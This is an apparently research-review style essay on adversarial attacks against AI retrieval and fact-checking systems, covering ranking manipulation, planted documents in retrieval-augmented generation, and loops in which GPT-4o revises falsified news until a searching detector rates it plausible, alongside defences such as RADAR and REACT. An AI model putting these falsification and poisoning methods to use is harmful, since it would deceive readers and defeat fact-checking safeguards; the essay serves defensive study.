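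The second is to rerun the search with a reworded query or a separately trained ranker, and to flag pages whose rank depends heavily on a small addition. Bigdeli and colleagues' own results weaken the case for parts of this idea. CRAFT's sentences did nearly as well on DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA as on MiniLM, so comparing two cross-encoders would expose few of them. Comparing a cross-encoder with RankZephyr might expose more. But unaltered pages also change rank between rankers. Some passages that MiniLM ranked between 51st and 100th were already below 100th on other rankers before any attack. Bigdeli and colleagues also expect CRAFT's text to withstand reworded queries better than cruder attacks do.

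*SilentRetrieval* (2026) gives indirect evidence on using a second ranker as a defence. Its planted passages reached the top ten in 84.6% of cases with a retriever alone, 73.2% when a small cross-encoder re-sorted the results, and 68.9% when the version of MiniLM that CRAFT attacked did the re-sorting. Re-sorting is a simpler defence than looking for disagreement between rankers, and the attack still succeeded in most cases. Re-sorting would presumably help less against CRAFT, which was trained on attacks against a cross-encoder.

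For the third defence, further training of the ranker, Bigdeli and colleagues suggest altered pages with corrected relevance labels as well as the penalty for large jumps in rank. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tried something close to this. They added a penalty to the training of a small ranker built on Qwen3, in essence

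$$\max\big(0,\; f(q,d') - f(q,d)\big)^2$$

where $f$ is the ranker's score, $d$ is the original passage and $d'$ is the same passage with an unrelated sentence added. The penalty is zero unless the addition raises the score. Before the training, an added sentence raised the score of a relevant passage 21.1% of the time, and afterwards 0.20% of the time, with no loss of search quality on ordinary queries.

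The protection did not carry over to other attacks. Success rates rose from 94.2% to 96.2% for simple edits, such as swapped letters and repeated words, and from 97.9% to 100% for attacks that swapped words using the ranker's internals. Training on several kinds of attack together gave broader protection, keeping the sentence attack's success rate at 0.32% and cutting that of simple edits to 80.8%. However, Tamber and colleagues used random sentences from MS MARCO and Wikipedia, while CRAFT's sentences are about the query. A ranker can learn fairly easily to ignore a sentence on another subject. A defence against CRAFT would need it to ignore padding on the right subject without also ignoring useful sentences from honest writers, which is much harder.

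### Finding planted documents without labelled attacks

Two of the three proposed defences need attacks to train on, which is the usual argument for building files like Diamond. In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) questions whether attack examples are needed for a related problem, detecting planted documents like those of PoisonedRAG. Levi's detector learns what honest documents normally look like and flags any that differ.

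For each of 100 questions, Levi gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, up to ten sets of five honest documents and asked for a summary of each set. Levi recorded three reference measurements for each summary: a score for the model's uncertainty about the words it wrote, a list of numbers representing the summary's meaning, and the activity in the model's last layer. Levi then replaced one or more of the five documents with false ones made by the PoisonedRAG method, measured again, and compared the results with the reference using a standard statistical test for outliers.

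The detector caught 2,010 of the 2,496 sets that contained a planted document and missed 486, or 19.5%. It missed the same number when the model answered the targeted question instead of writing a summary, so a defender would not need to know which question the attacker had targeted. The uncertainty score alone caught all 2,010 sets, and the other two measurements added none, although Levi describes the three as partly complementary.

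Levi's explanation is that planted documents contradict honest ones, which makes the model less certain. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, found the opposite with the same attack method and the same size of Llama model. Answers based on planted documents were more confident than honest ones, and ten answers to the same question were more alike. Both findings can be right, because the two studies used different instructions and partly different questions. Levi's outlier test could work even if planted documents make the model more certain, because it flags unusually low values as well as unusually high ones.

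Ren and colleagues built their own detector on attention, the weight that a language model gives to each part of its input as it writes. They found that planted documents receive much of this weight. They measured this with entropy, which is high when the weight is spread evenly. Five documents with equal shares have an entropy of 1.61, but if one document takes 80% and the others 5% each, the entropy is 0.78. Their classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 83% on HotpotQA, the question set that Levi used, and 91% and 93% on two others. But they trained it on labelled examples of the same attack they tested it on, so its scores don't show how well it would detect a new attack.

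Levi did not measure how often the method raises false alarms, which could decide whether it is usable. Suppose it wrongly flagged 5% of honest sets, which is not pessimistic for an outlier test at a significance level of 0.1, and that one set in 1,000 contained a planted document. Among 100,000 sets there would be about 80 correct alerts and 5,000 false ones. The method also needs honest documents that have already been vetted, and in the experiment these were about the same question as the planted ones. A search engine or an email assistant rarely has such documents for its next user's question.

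*GuardRAG* (2026) also needs no labels. In 896 of 900 cases across three attacks, the planted documents for a query were closer in meaning to each other than to the legitimate ones, so the defence groups similar documents and removes suspicious groups. This depends on the attacker planting several documents per query, but CRAFT promotes one existing page by adding one sentence, which leaves no group to find. Levi's detector might also miss a CRAFT page, because the page's original text is unchanged and need not contradict anything. Nobody has tested either defence on ranking attacks. Even for planted documents, testing still requires labelled attacks, because Levi needed the PoisonedRAG texts to discover that the detector misses about a fifth of them.

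## News stories falsified until a fact-checking model accepts them

In *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, Sanxing Chen, Yukun Huang and Bhuwan Dhingra of Duke University had a language model alter the facts in true news stories while keeping most of the wording. The model then revised the false versions over six rounds to fool a detector that looks up related news. By the end, the detector rated many of the false stories about as plausible as the true ones. The team wanted a harder test for fact-checking models because they thought the usual tests no longer measured fact-checking.

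### Why old fact-checks make a poor test

Researchers usually test these models on claims that a fact-checking website has already rated. Chen and colleagues collected 9,244 claims from PolitiFact, which mostly rates statements about American politics, and 3,212 from Snopes, which investigates rumours of all kinds. The claims run from 2015 or 2016 to 2024. The researchers asked several language models to rate each claim without searching and compared the results by year.

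OpenAI's GPT-4o was nearly perfect on old Snopes claims, but its performance dropped around the date its training data ended. With Google results, it was nearly perfect again. This is probably because popular rumours and their rulings are widely available online, so the answer was either in the model's training data or in the search results.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of the search leak when they tested models on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims. With web search on, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers. One remedy, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), is to have a language model delete every sentence that gives away the ruling before the fact-checking model sees the article.

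Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured the two leaks separately on AVeriTeC, a public set of real claims with web evidence. Evidence published after the claim raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%, but only about half of that gain came strictly from hindsight, and the rest came from having more evidence to read. To look for memorised answers, they hid the names in each claim and gave the model no evidence. The share of true claims that it recognised fell from 42% to 13%. This drop probably overstates the role of memory, because hiding names also removes information anyone would need to judge the claim, such as which country is said to have developed a vaccine and against which disease.

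On PolitiFact, by contrast, models did better on newer claims, including those made after their training data ended, so memory can't explain the trend. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa, a small 2019 model with far less world knowledge. Its ROC-AUC was 68.0% when trained on claims from 2015 and tested on claims from 2016, and 76.5% when trained on 2022 and tested on 2023 and 2024. The upward trend remained when the speaker's name was removed, when the date was removed and when the claims were paraphrased.

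The false claims themselves had changed. GPT-4o's ratings of true claims stayed about level over the years, while its ratings of false ones fell. PolitiFact now gives a larger share of outright "false" rulings and fewer of the milder "barely true". The claims also read differently. A checker would need budget records to refute a 2015 claim that state legislators had quietly moved $2 billion from education to road building. A claim from 2024 said that crime in Venezuela had fallen by 67% because the country was sending its criminals to the United States, which a model might reject on tone alone. But the 2024 examples also include a quotation wrongly credited to Winston Churchill, which a checker would have to look up.

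I agree that PolitiFact tests the wrong skill, but I think it still challenges good models. GPT-4o's ROC-AUC on PolitiFact claims from 2021 to 2024 was only about 82%. The task is also much harder with PolitiFact's six ratings than with true or false. Without search, none of the standard models that DeVerna and colleagues tested scored above about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), the much newer GPT-5.4 recognised 91% of the false and mostly false claims but only 66% of the true and mostly true ones.

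### Six rounds against a detector that searches

Chen and colleagues started from 431 stories that NBC News published between 1 and 13 March 2024, after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. Each story consisted of a headline and a short description, averaging 41 words. GPT-4o was used for every step in the loop.

In each round it wrote eight altered versions of a story, and two checks then removed the unsuitable ones. For the first check, GPT-4o answered ten times whether a version conflicted with the original, and the version stayed in only if more than eight answers were yes. The second check required more than 60% of the words to overlap. If no version passed, the generator wrote a new batch. The detector then rated the remaining versions for plausibility from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated one went forward:

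$$\hat f=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F} g(f\mid c)$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of versions that passed both checks, $c$ is the related news and $g$ is the detector's rating. A program then used the winning version's headline to search an archive of 811,000 news articles from the same month. The detector read the five best matches and listed what looked suspicious in the story, and the generator received that list for the next round. To save money, the program searched only for each round's winner, so the detector rated new versions against the articles found for the previous winner.

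The contradiction check keeps the generator from restoring the true facts, which would be the easiest way to make a false story more plausible. The check doesn't require the error to matter, however, and some of the generator's changes look like typing mistakes, such as one wrong letter in a person's name.

In one example, the original story reported low turnout on Friday in Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over mandatory hijab laws, which followed the death of Mahsa Amini. In round one, the generator moved the story to Saudi Arabia. The detector rated it 2.06, with the explanation that Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. In round three, the story was back in Iran, but the protests were about fuel prices, and the rating was 3.52. By round five, the vote had moved to Saturday and the protests were about local council policies after a building collapse in Abadan.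 That version got 9.17, close to the average of 9.3 for true stories.

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had learned to write deceptive details that the detector misses even when it has the right articles. But the detector's list of suspicious points for the round-five version included both the wrong day and the wrong cause of the protests. GPT-4o produced the list and the rating in response to separate prompts, and for the rating it was told to give only a number. So the model could find the errors, but its rating did not reflect them. The list can't replace the rating, because the detector had to name three suspicious points for any story, true or false. When the detector reasoned before rating, its ROC-AUC with Google results rose from 84.7% to 86.2%, but with 402 stories of each kind, a gain that small could be due to chance.

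### What the generator learns from a detector that looks things up

A detector without search can only check whether a story contradicts itself or what the model learned in training, which helps little with recent news. GPT-4o without search had a ROC-AUC of 58.5% after one round, close to chance, so the generator had little room to lower it further. Such a detector also gives low scores to true stories that are odd. It gave the real NBC stories an average of 7.8 but scored some as low as 3.3. The low-rated stories included a report on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and one about the White House replying to a *Sesame Street* character's post on inflation. With search, the average rose to 9.3 and more than half of the true stories got the maximum score.

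Newer models still have this problem with odd but true stories. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 11 of 50 real entertainment stories fake. When the researchers rewrote the stories in a more serious news style, it labelled 16 fake, so the gossipy tone was probably not the main reason for the errors.

A detector that searches can cite coverage that contradicts a particular detail, and its explanation gives the generator facts about the event that it never learned in training. To see how much this helps, Chen and colleagues ran the loop again with explanations from a detector that did not search, then tested both sets of fakes on GPT-4o with the news archive. After six rounds, GPT-4o's ROC-AUC was 64.9% on the fakes written with search-based explanations and 71.4% on the others.

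Search made the attack stronger, but the loop worked fairly well without it. When the explanations were written without search, the detector's ROC-AUC fell almost 14 points from 85.1% in round one. Two other variants gave the generator no explanation and only used the detector's ratings to pick the best version. They lowered ROC-AUC by about 4 points between the first and second rounds, compared with 5.5 for the full method. The team stopped them there to save money, so it is unclear how much selection alone would have lowered ROC-AUC by round six.

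### Results by detector and source of evidence

The team tested the fakes on five models from 2024 or earlier. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC on the first-round fakes, then on the last-round fakes.

| Detector | No search | News archive | Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.5%, 48.8% | 82.4%, 64.9% | 93.1%, 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 60.5%, 54.0% | 81.3%, 67.4% | 93.3%, 86.6% |
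| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.6%, 51.6% | 74.9%, 62.8% | 82.6%, 73.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.0%, 50.7% | 76.1%, 62.4% | 84.1%, 76.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7%, 50.3% | 69.3%, 57.6% | 78.2%, 69.3% |

The generator was run only against GPT-4o with the news archive, which lost the most, 17.5 points. The other four models, also using the archive, lost between 12 and 14 points on the same fakes. The attack therefore transfers, although all five models were given the same kind of instruction and the same archive.

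Google results protected every model better than the archive did, partly because the search was better. For the Saudi version of the election story, the archive returned articles about an Irish referendum, a Venezuelan presidential election and Canadian telephone prices, while Google's top result was a report on the Iranian vote. The search query was the headline written by the generator, so a falsified headline can also lead the detector away from the evidence against it.

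Both sources let the detectors read reports published days after the story they were judging, because the archive covered the whole of March 2024 and the team ran its searches after the events. A fact-checker working on the day of the election would have had less evidence. This hindsight should have had little effect on the fall in ROC-AUC, because the detectors had the same late evidence for first-round and last-round fakes.

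The loop accounts for less of the difficulty than it first appears to. Without search, GPT-4o scored between 81.8% and 88.8% on four earlier sets of machine-written fake news that other teams had made in a single pass from PolitiFact claims and celebrity gossip. On the new fakes, it scored 58.5% in round one and 48.8% in the last round. At least 23 points of the gap were therefore present by the end of round one, and the later rounds added about 10. Much of the gap probably comes from using news that the models had never seen.

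### What the human check shows about people

The researchers read all 431 pairs from the last round and removed 29 in which the rewritten story did not contradict the original, leaving 402 true stories and 402 false ones. Anyone who runs the pipeline without this check should expect about 7% of the "fake" stories to carry the wrong label.

The researchers also shuffled 100 stories from the last round, hid the labels and checked each story with Google. They judged 99 correctly, which is good evidence that the labels are right and that a careful person can find the errors. It also means the detectors have room to improve, since much of the evidence people used was available to a model with the same search engine.

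But the result doesn't show how well the stories would fool ordinary readers. The researchers did the checking, and they knew that many of the stories were falsified and had time to look each one up. Someone scrolling past a headline has no such warning and rarely searches. Also, no experiment shows that readers believe the last-round fakes more than the first-round ones. The loop selected for GPT-4o's ratings, and a change that raises those ratings, such as moving an election by a day, may make no difference to a reader. Showing both versions to people who can't search would test this.

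Other experiments suggest that people do badly without a search engine, though most tested a different skill. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell machine-written news from human-written news. A reader who cannot tell them apart could still notice a false fact. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) is more relevant, and reports that more suspicious people were no more accurate and that fatigue lowered detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points.

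Like the Diamond set of ranking attacks, the dataset contains patterns that a detector could learn instead of checking facts. The false stories average 53 words and the true ones 41, and GPT-4o helped produce every false one. Chen and colleagues warn that such patterns may limit the data's use for training.

### Newer models

All five detectors are now old, and the published results for newer models on this dataset are for small ones. Ma and colleagues, who call the dataset AdvFake-News-Please and later used it to evaluate RADAR, tested three models of about four billion parameters on it without further training. With retrieval, Qwen3 scored 59.4%, Gemma 3 55.9% and Phi-3.5-mini 68.4%. Phi-3.5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o did with the archive (64.9%), perhaps because the loop had tuned the fakes to GPT-4o's ratings, although Ma and colleagues also set up the search differently. They then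 had a newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, write a fresh set of fakes, on which the same three detectors scored lower, between 52.1% and 60.4%.

Today's best models may well have learned the outcomes of the events in the 402 pairs during training, which is the problem that led Chen and colleagues to build the set. GPT-5.2's training data, for example, runs to August 2025, and the events are from March 2024. The set is a fair test of reasoning about unseen news only for models whose training data ends before March 2024, so testing current models fairly requires new stories.

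In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) test models on new stories, which they plan to replace every month. The first edition has 4,392 claims about 737 events in November 2025. A language model wrote the claims from news coverage and people checked them, but nobody revised the false ones to get past a detector. Models must label each claim real, fake or ambiguous, so random guessing would get about 33% right. With evidence from up to three days after the event, GPT-4o got 74.0% right, GPT-5.2 77.3%, GPT-5.1 81.0% and Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B 82.1%.

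Models released more than a year after GPT-4o scored only 3 to 8 points higher. The test may understate their progress because its stored evidence consists of page titles, outlets and dates, and a better reader can't learn much more from a title. GPT-5.1 still scored 78.6% on the day of the event, so the extra three days of coverage helped less than one might expect.

Newer attacks also work on detectors that search. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reworded claims without changing their factual content and cut the accuracy of a search-enabled fact-checker from 78.7% to 53.7%. Chen's loop changes the facts and mostly keeps the wording, so a detector would have to withstand both kinds of attack. Rerunning the loop on this month's news, with a current model as both generator and detector, would show whether detection has improved relative to generation since 2024. The result is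 hard to predict because a stronger model is better at both.

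## RADAR, a fake-news detector trained against its own generator

Ma and colleagues, at National Taiwan University, train both the generator and the detector in RADAR. In each round, a language model falsifies real news stories, the detector judges them, and both adjust. The generator is there only to train the detector, which is the part the researchers want to keep. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* improved only the fakes, because its detector was the same in round six as in round one.

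RADAR was tested on the true and false stories from Chen's loop, so the test fakes came from GPT-4o and not from RADAR's own generator. The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 74.2%, 75.1% or 75.6%, depending on which of three small language models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 or Phi-3.5-mini) it had trained against. The same three models scored between 55.9% and 68.4% when used as detectors with retrieval but no training. GPT-4o scored 64.9% with the same news archive, about 10 points below RADAR, and 86.1% with Google results, about 11 points above it.

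These scores come from the current version of the paper. The first version reported 87.0% with Qwen3 as the generator. Ma and colleagues have since changed how the generator picks falsifications and gets criticism, and the result with Qwen3 is now almost 13 points lower, a bigger difference than most of the effects they measure.

### The same archive, searched for two purposes

The generator and the detector both search the same news archive that Chen's detector used. In the first version, Ma and colleagues removed the original true stories and close copies of them, so that the detector couldn't look up the original and compare. They kept other outlets' reports of the same events.

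The generator searches with the true story and retrieves three passages, which it uses as a guide to what looks normal, such as which officials usually comment on an accident or how large the numbers tend to be. The detector searches with the story it is classifying and retrieves three passages as evidence, so for a fake, the search starts from a falsified text. Chen's detector had the same problem, and it searched with the headline alone. RADAR searches with the whole story, which should help, because one changed fact alters a whole story less than it alters a headline.

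The type of search and the number of passages both matter. The table gives the finished detector's ROC-AUC with a search that compares meanings.

| Generator | 1 passage | 3 passages | 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 66.5% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 65.0% | 75.1% | 72.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% |

Searching by word matching gave at best 71.2%, 69.2% and 64.0%. Ma and colleagues think five passages do worse than three because the extra ones distract the detector. Another possible cause is that five passages could push part of the story out of the detector's input. The evidence goes in front of the story, and the detector in the first version read at most 512 tokens, though that limit may no longer apply.

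The scores in the middle column are also the headline results. Ma and colleagues apparently chose the search settings on the same test they report, which makes these figures somewhat optimistic. But three passages gave the best results for all three generators, so the choice is probably not due to chance.

### One round of training

The generator falsifies the same 500 real articles in every round. For each article, a program picks one of five kinds of falsification at random. The five kinds are replacing a person, place or organisation; changing a number or date; reversing the outcome; blaming the wrong cause; and adding an invented detail such as a quotation. Chen and colleagues left the choice of falsification to GPT-4o.

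The detector takes each fake with its three passages and returns the probability that the story is real. If the probability is low, the generator gets written criticism the next time it rewrites that article. If it is high, the generator gets only the score. The fakes that the detector rated most likely to be real go into a small store, and the generator gets one of them as an example in later rounds.

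Next, the detector trains on all the fakes from the round and an equal number of real articles. For a fake to which the detector gave a probability $p$ of being real, the training reduces

$$-\log(1-p)$$

A fake scored at 0.7 contributes 1.20 to this loss and one scored at 0.1 contributes 0.11, so the detector learns mostly from the fakes it missed.

The real articles are a fresh random sample, not the originals of the fakes. Since the generator keeps falsifying the same 500 stories, the detector might learn that certain events are always fake, which would not help on the test stories. Training on each fake together with its original would prevent this.

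The generator's training is much lighter. Each round, the program draws one example from the best successes and makes one small update to the generator, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The first version has six rounds, so the generator gets only six updates, whereas CRAFT learned from thousands of examples. Nearly all of the generator's adaptation must therefore come from the criticism and examples in its input.

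### What the criticism contains

The example in the first version is about where to pre-order an edition of the video game *Final Fantasy 15* before its launch on 14 February 2025. The criticism flagged the words "2025", "launch", "February", "ahead" and "order", gave "factual inconsistency" as the reason, and advised the generator to make the dates, numbers and names consistent and to reword the flagged terms.

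This criticism was less informed than it looks, because the program gave "factual inconsistency" as the reason whenever the detector was confident that a story was fake and no other pattern, such as sensational language or vague sourcing, explained it. Each reason came with a stock sentence of advice.

The flagged words had the most attention in the detector's last layer, which is weak evidence that they were wrong. Ma and colleagues show this for a sentence about the founders of the record label Roc-A-Fella. Names received the most attention in both the true and falsified versions. The top three words were the names of the co-founder Kareem "Biggs" Burke in the true sentence, and those of the false co-founder who replaced him in the fake. The top five for the fake also left out Lil Wayne and Dr. Dre, whom the generator had wrongly made co-founders as well.

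The current version changes both parts. It finds suspicious words with integrated gradients, a method that compares the story with a blank input and measures how much each word moves the detector's score along the way:

$$w_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the detector's score, $x$ the numbers that represent the story, $x'$ the blank input, and $\alpha$ the position between the two. Unlike attention weights, the weights $w_i$ add up to the difference between the story's score and the blank input's score.

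The generator's base model, with the RADAR training switched off, now writes the reasons and the advice. Its input is the score, the flagged words, the fake and the true original. The detector can only classify, so the reasons are the base model's guess at what led to the score. Because the base model can compare the fake with the original, it may point to an error that did not affect the score.

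The criticism seems to make a modest difference, as it did in the early rounds of Chen's loop. In the first version, the detector scored 87.0% in the full system, 85.3% without the criticism, 85.2% without the examples of earlier successes and 84.2% without either.

### What retrieval adds

Ma and colleagues trained a detector with every combination of retrieval on or off for the generator and the detector. Across the three generators, giving the generator style samples improved the detector's ROC-AUC by 2.2 to 9.8 points, and giving the detector evidence improved it by 6.1 to 15.5 points. The evidence helped more in most settings. The style samples may help because a detector that trains on more realistic fakes has fewer crude mistakes to rely on.

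The first version includes the same test for Qwen3 alone, with higher scores. The table gives these scores after the first and last rounds.

| Retrieval | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| Generator only | 68.7% | 74.8% |
| Detector only | 70.9% | 80.3% |
| Both sides | 72.3% | 87.0% |

Ma and colleagues credit evidence for the detector with 9.35 points, but that is the gain from the first round to the last in the "detector only" row, which includes the effects of both retrieval and training. In the last round, evidence added 8.3 points when the generator had no samples and 12.1 when it had them. After one round, it had added less than one point without the samples and 3.6 with them, so the detector apparently had to learn to use evidence.

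The first row of the table is the most worrying. A detector that sees no evidence and knows nothing about March 2024 should do little better than guessing on these stories, and three general-purpose language models without retrieval scored between 44.2% and 51.6%. RADAR's detector scored 70.2% after a single round, most likely because it had learned to recognize the style of machine-written stories. People wrote every real story and language models wrote every fake, in both training and testing.

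The current version probably has this problem too. Evidence added at most 15.5 points in that version, so the detectors that score 74% to 76% with it must score at least 59% without it. Such a detector could reject a true story that a reporter drafted with a language model and accept a false story that a person wrote. One remedy would be to have the generator also reword true stories without changing any facts, and to label those as real. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar use of paraphrasing for their own data.

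### How much the scores can bear

If the test used all 402 true and 402 false stories, the choice of stories alone gives a ROC-AUC of 75% a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. Ma and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, so variation between runs adds further uncertainty. The differences between the three generators are therefore too small to be meaningful, and the smallest gain from generator retrieval, 2.2 points, could be chance. The gains of 10 points or more are too large to explain this way.

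They also used only one dataset. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. Verma trained three detectors on a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake articles, and the best of them was nearly perfect on other articles from that collection. On LIAR, a set of short claims rated by PolitiFact, all three had a ROC-AUC between 54% and 57%. The real articles in the training data all came from one news agency and the fakes came from other outlets, which made them unusually easy to tell apart. RADAR's fakes start out as ordinary news stories, so its performance should drop less on new data, but only a test on another dataset can show how much less.

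Ma and colleagues also tested RADAR on fresh fakes by a second attacker, GPT-5.3 Instant, which had no part in the training. RADAR scored about 69%, which is 5 to 7 points below the main result but well above the 52.1% to 60.4% of the untrained models. GPT-5.3 Instant wrote these fakes without feedback from RADAR. An attacker who could revise each story after seeing the detector's score would probably do better, as Chen's loop did against GPT-4o.

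Retrieval also helps only when it finds relevant articles. Ma and colleagues grouped the test stories by how much they overlapped with the retrieved articles. Evidence helped about equally at moderate and high overlap, which suggests that the detector wasn't just finding near-copies, but loosely related evidence didn't help. Retrieval would usually find only loosely related evidence for a local story, an exclusive or the first hour of a breaking event, when a false report is hardest to check by other means.

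Ma and colleagues also had no people judge how convincing the fakes were.

### What a score of 75% would mean on the job

ROC-AUC doesn't measure how many fakes a detector catches at a given rate of false alarms. Suppose the scores of real and fake stories follow bell curves of the same width, and an editor sets the cut-off so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of real stories. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 75% would then catch about 24% of the fakes. At 69%, the level against GPT-5.3 Instant, it would catch about 17%.

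The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common fakes are, which is the subject of *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026). On a platform that screens 10,000 posts, 100 of them fake, the detector with 75% would flag 24 fakes and 495 real posts, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct. A newsroom desk that receives 100 doubtful tips, half of them false, would get about 12 correct alarms and two or three wrong ones. The detector is useless to the platform but of some use to the desk, which would still have to find the other 38 false tips itself.

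Meta's moderators and software removed less than 1% of posts in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct. These figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, including nudity, which is easier to recognise than a false date. For RADAR's alarms to be right as often as Facebook's removals at the same cut-off, about two thirds of the posts it screened would have to be fake.

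A detector at this level could still help people decide what to check first. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) similarly saw AI systems that write notes on misleading posts as a support rather than a replacement. In a Reuters Institute article, the fact-checking specialist Alexios Mantzarlis said he thought Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, was a solid tool for large collections of articles, but he was "extremely worried" about its use in individual cases.

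### Improving by rewriting instructions

RADAR's generator adapts mostly through its input, while its detector adapts through training. *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (Tian, Ho and Chen, 2025) presents SALF, which trains neither the generator nor the detector. Both are language models accessed over the internet, and only their written instructions change.

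SALF instead starts from stories that are already false, taken from Weibo21, a set of Chinese social media posts, and GossipCop, a set of English celebrity news. The generator, DeepSeek V3, rewords each story to make it more believable while keeping its meaning. Neither the generator nor the detector uses retrieval.

The detector runs a debate in which three copies of GPT-4o mini argue that the story is true, three argue that it is false, and another model acts as judge. The debate has opening statements, questions, rebuttals and closing statements. Afterwards, one language model lists the weaknesses that the debate exposed, another turns the list into proposed changes to the generator's instructions, and a third writes the new instructions. Tian and colleagues call these steps the loss, the gradient and the update, by analogy with ordinary training. The analogy is loose, because the new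 instructions are not guaranteed to be better.

The detector's instructions change only when it misses a fake. The system then extracts the deceptive strategy from the generator's instructions and gives it to the debaters who argue that stories are false. A real defender would never see the attacker's instructions, so this setup is close to a best case for the defence.

Tian and colleagues used F1 to measure the attack's effect on five other detectors. F1 combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the F1 scores on fakes before and after one round of rewording.

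| Detector | Weibo21 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.67, 0.19 | 0.45, 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.72, 0.11 | 0.34, 0.12 |
| ENDEF | 0.71, 0.50 | 0.61, 0.59 |
| ARG | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.66, 0.57 |
| ARG-D | 0.75, 0.36 | 0.62, 0.50 |

The average fall was 53.4% on the Chinese stories and 34.2% on the English ones, but the two general-purpose language models lost far more than the small trained detectors. ENDEF, a small model trained to rely less on which people and organisations a story names, lost only 4% on GossipCop. ARG, a small trained model that also uses the output of a large one, lost 14%, and ARG-D, a version that works without the large model, lost 19%. This supports Ma and colleagues' decision to train a small detector instead of prompting a large one.

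The first round of rewording lowered ARG's F1 on GossipCop from 0.66 to 0.57, and the second lowered it to 0.50. Tian and colleagues still describe the process as close to convergence, because the generator's reward rose by only 0.015 and their rule is to stop when the gain is below 0.05. The reward gives equal weight to evading the debate and staying close to the original meaning.

The defence improved much less than the attack. After one change to its instructions, the debating detector caught 21.7% of the reworded fakes from Weibo21, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of those from GossipCop, up from 44.9%. Tian and colleagues report these as F1 gains of 7.3 and 7.7 points. But the test contained only fakes, so a detector that called every story fake would have scored 100%. Warning the debaters about a deceptive strategy may have made them more suspicious of everything, which could be checked by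 adding real stories to the test.

Unlike Ma and colleagues, Tian and colleagues also asked people to judge the results. For each dataset, evaluators labelled 100 reworded fakes and 100 real stories, and they found that the rewording had kept the original meaning in 98% of cases. In one of the failures, the rewording added an argument in a grocery store to a story about a celebrity break-up. On GossipCop, the evaluators' F1 on fakes was 0.62 for the original versions and 0.21 for the reworded ones.

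The size of that fall is doubtful, because no set of answers could produce all three scores reported for the original versions. An accuracy of 0.812 and an F1 of 0.615 on fakes imply an average F1 over real and fake stories of about 0.75, but Tian and colleagues report 0.702. The scores for the reworded stories are consistent with each other, and imply that the evaluators recognised about 14 of the 100 fakes and called about 18 of the 100 real stories fake. On Weibo21 they did better, recognising about 40 fakes and calling about 17 real stories fake.

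## REACT, a detector of machine-written text trained on its attacker's rewrites

RADAR probably learned to recognise the style of language models by accident, because models wrote every fake story it trained on. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, built the detector REACT to recognise that style. They trained it to tell machine-written from human-written text, whether or not the text is true, even after an attacker has reworded the machine text to sound human.

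REACT is designed for a defender who has only 32 to 256 labelled texts to train on. Ordinary detectors perform poorly with so few. After training on 64 texts from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors, a classifier built on RoBERTa labelled 69% of the test texts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The 2023 RADAR detector, which is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' system, got 70%. When a language model first rewrote the machine texts to sound human, the accuracy of all the earlier detectors in this comparison fell close to chance.

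### Writing samples in place of facts

REACT's attacker and detector take turns during training. The attacker uses Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to rewrite passages so that the detector classifies them as human writing. The attacker receives only the detector's label for each rewrite, not a score, so it trains a small stand-in classifier to predict those labels and give a probability for any text.

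The retrieval pool holds earlier texts rather than facts. At first, these are the defender's own training texts, some written by people and some by machines. Before each rewrite, the stand-in scores every text in the pool, and the program retrieves the most human-like and the most machine-like. The generator imitates the style of the human-like text and avoids the patterns of the machine-like one.

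RADAR's generator also used retrieved news as a model of style, but that news was on the same subject as the story. REACT does not search by subject. At any given moment it would pick the same two samples for every passage, so this is retrieval only in a loose sense.

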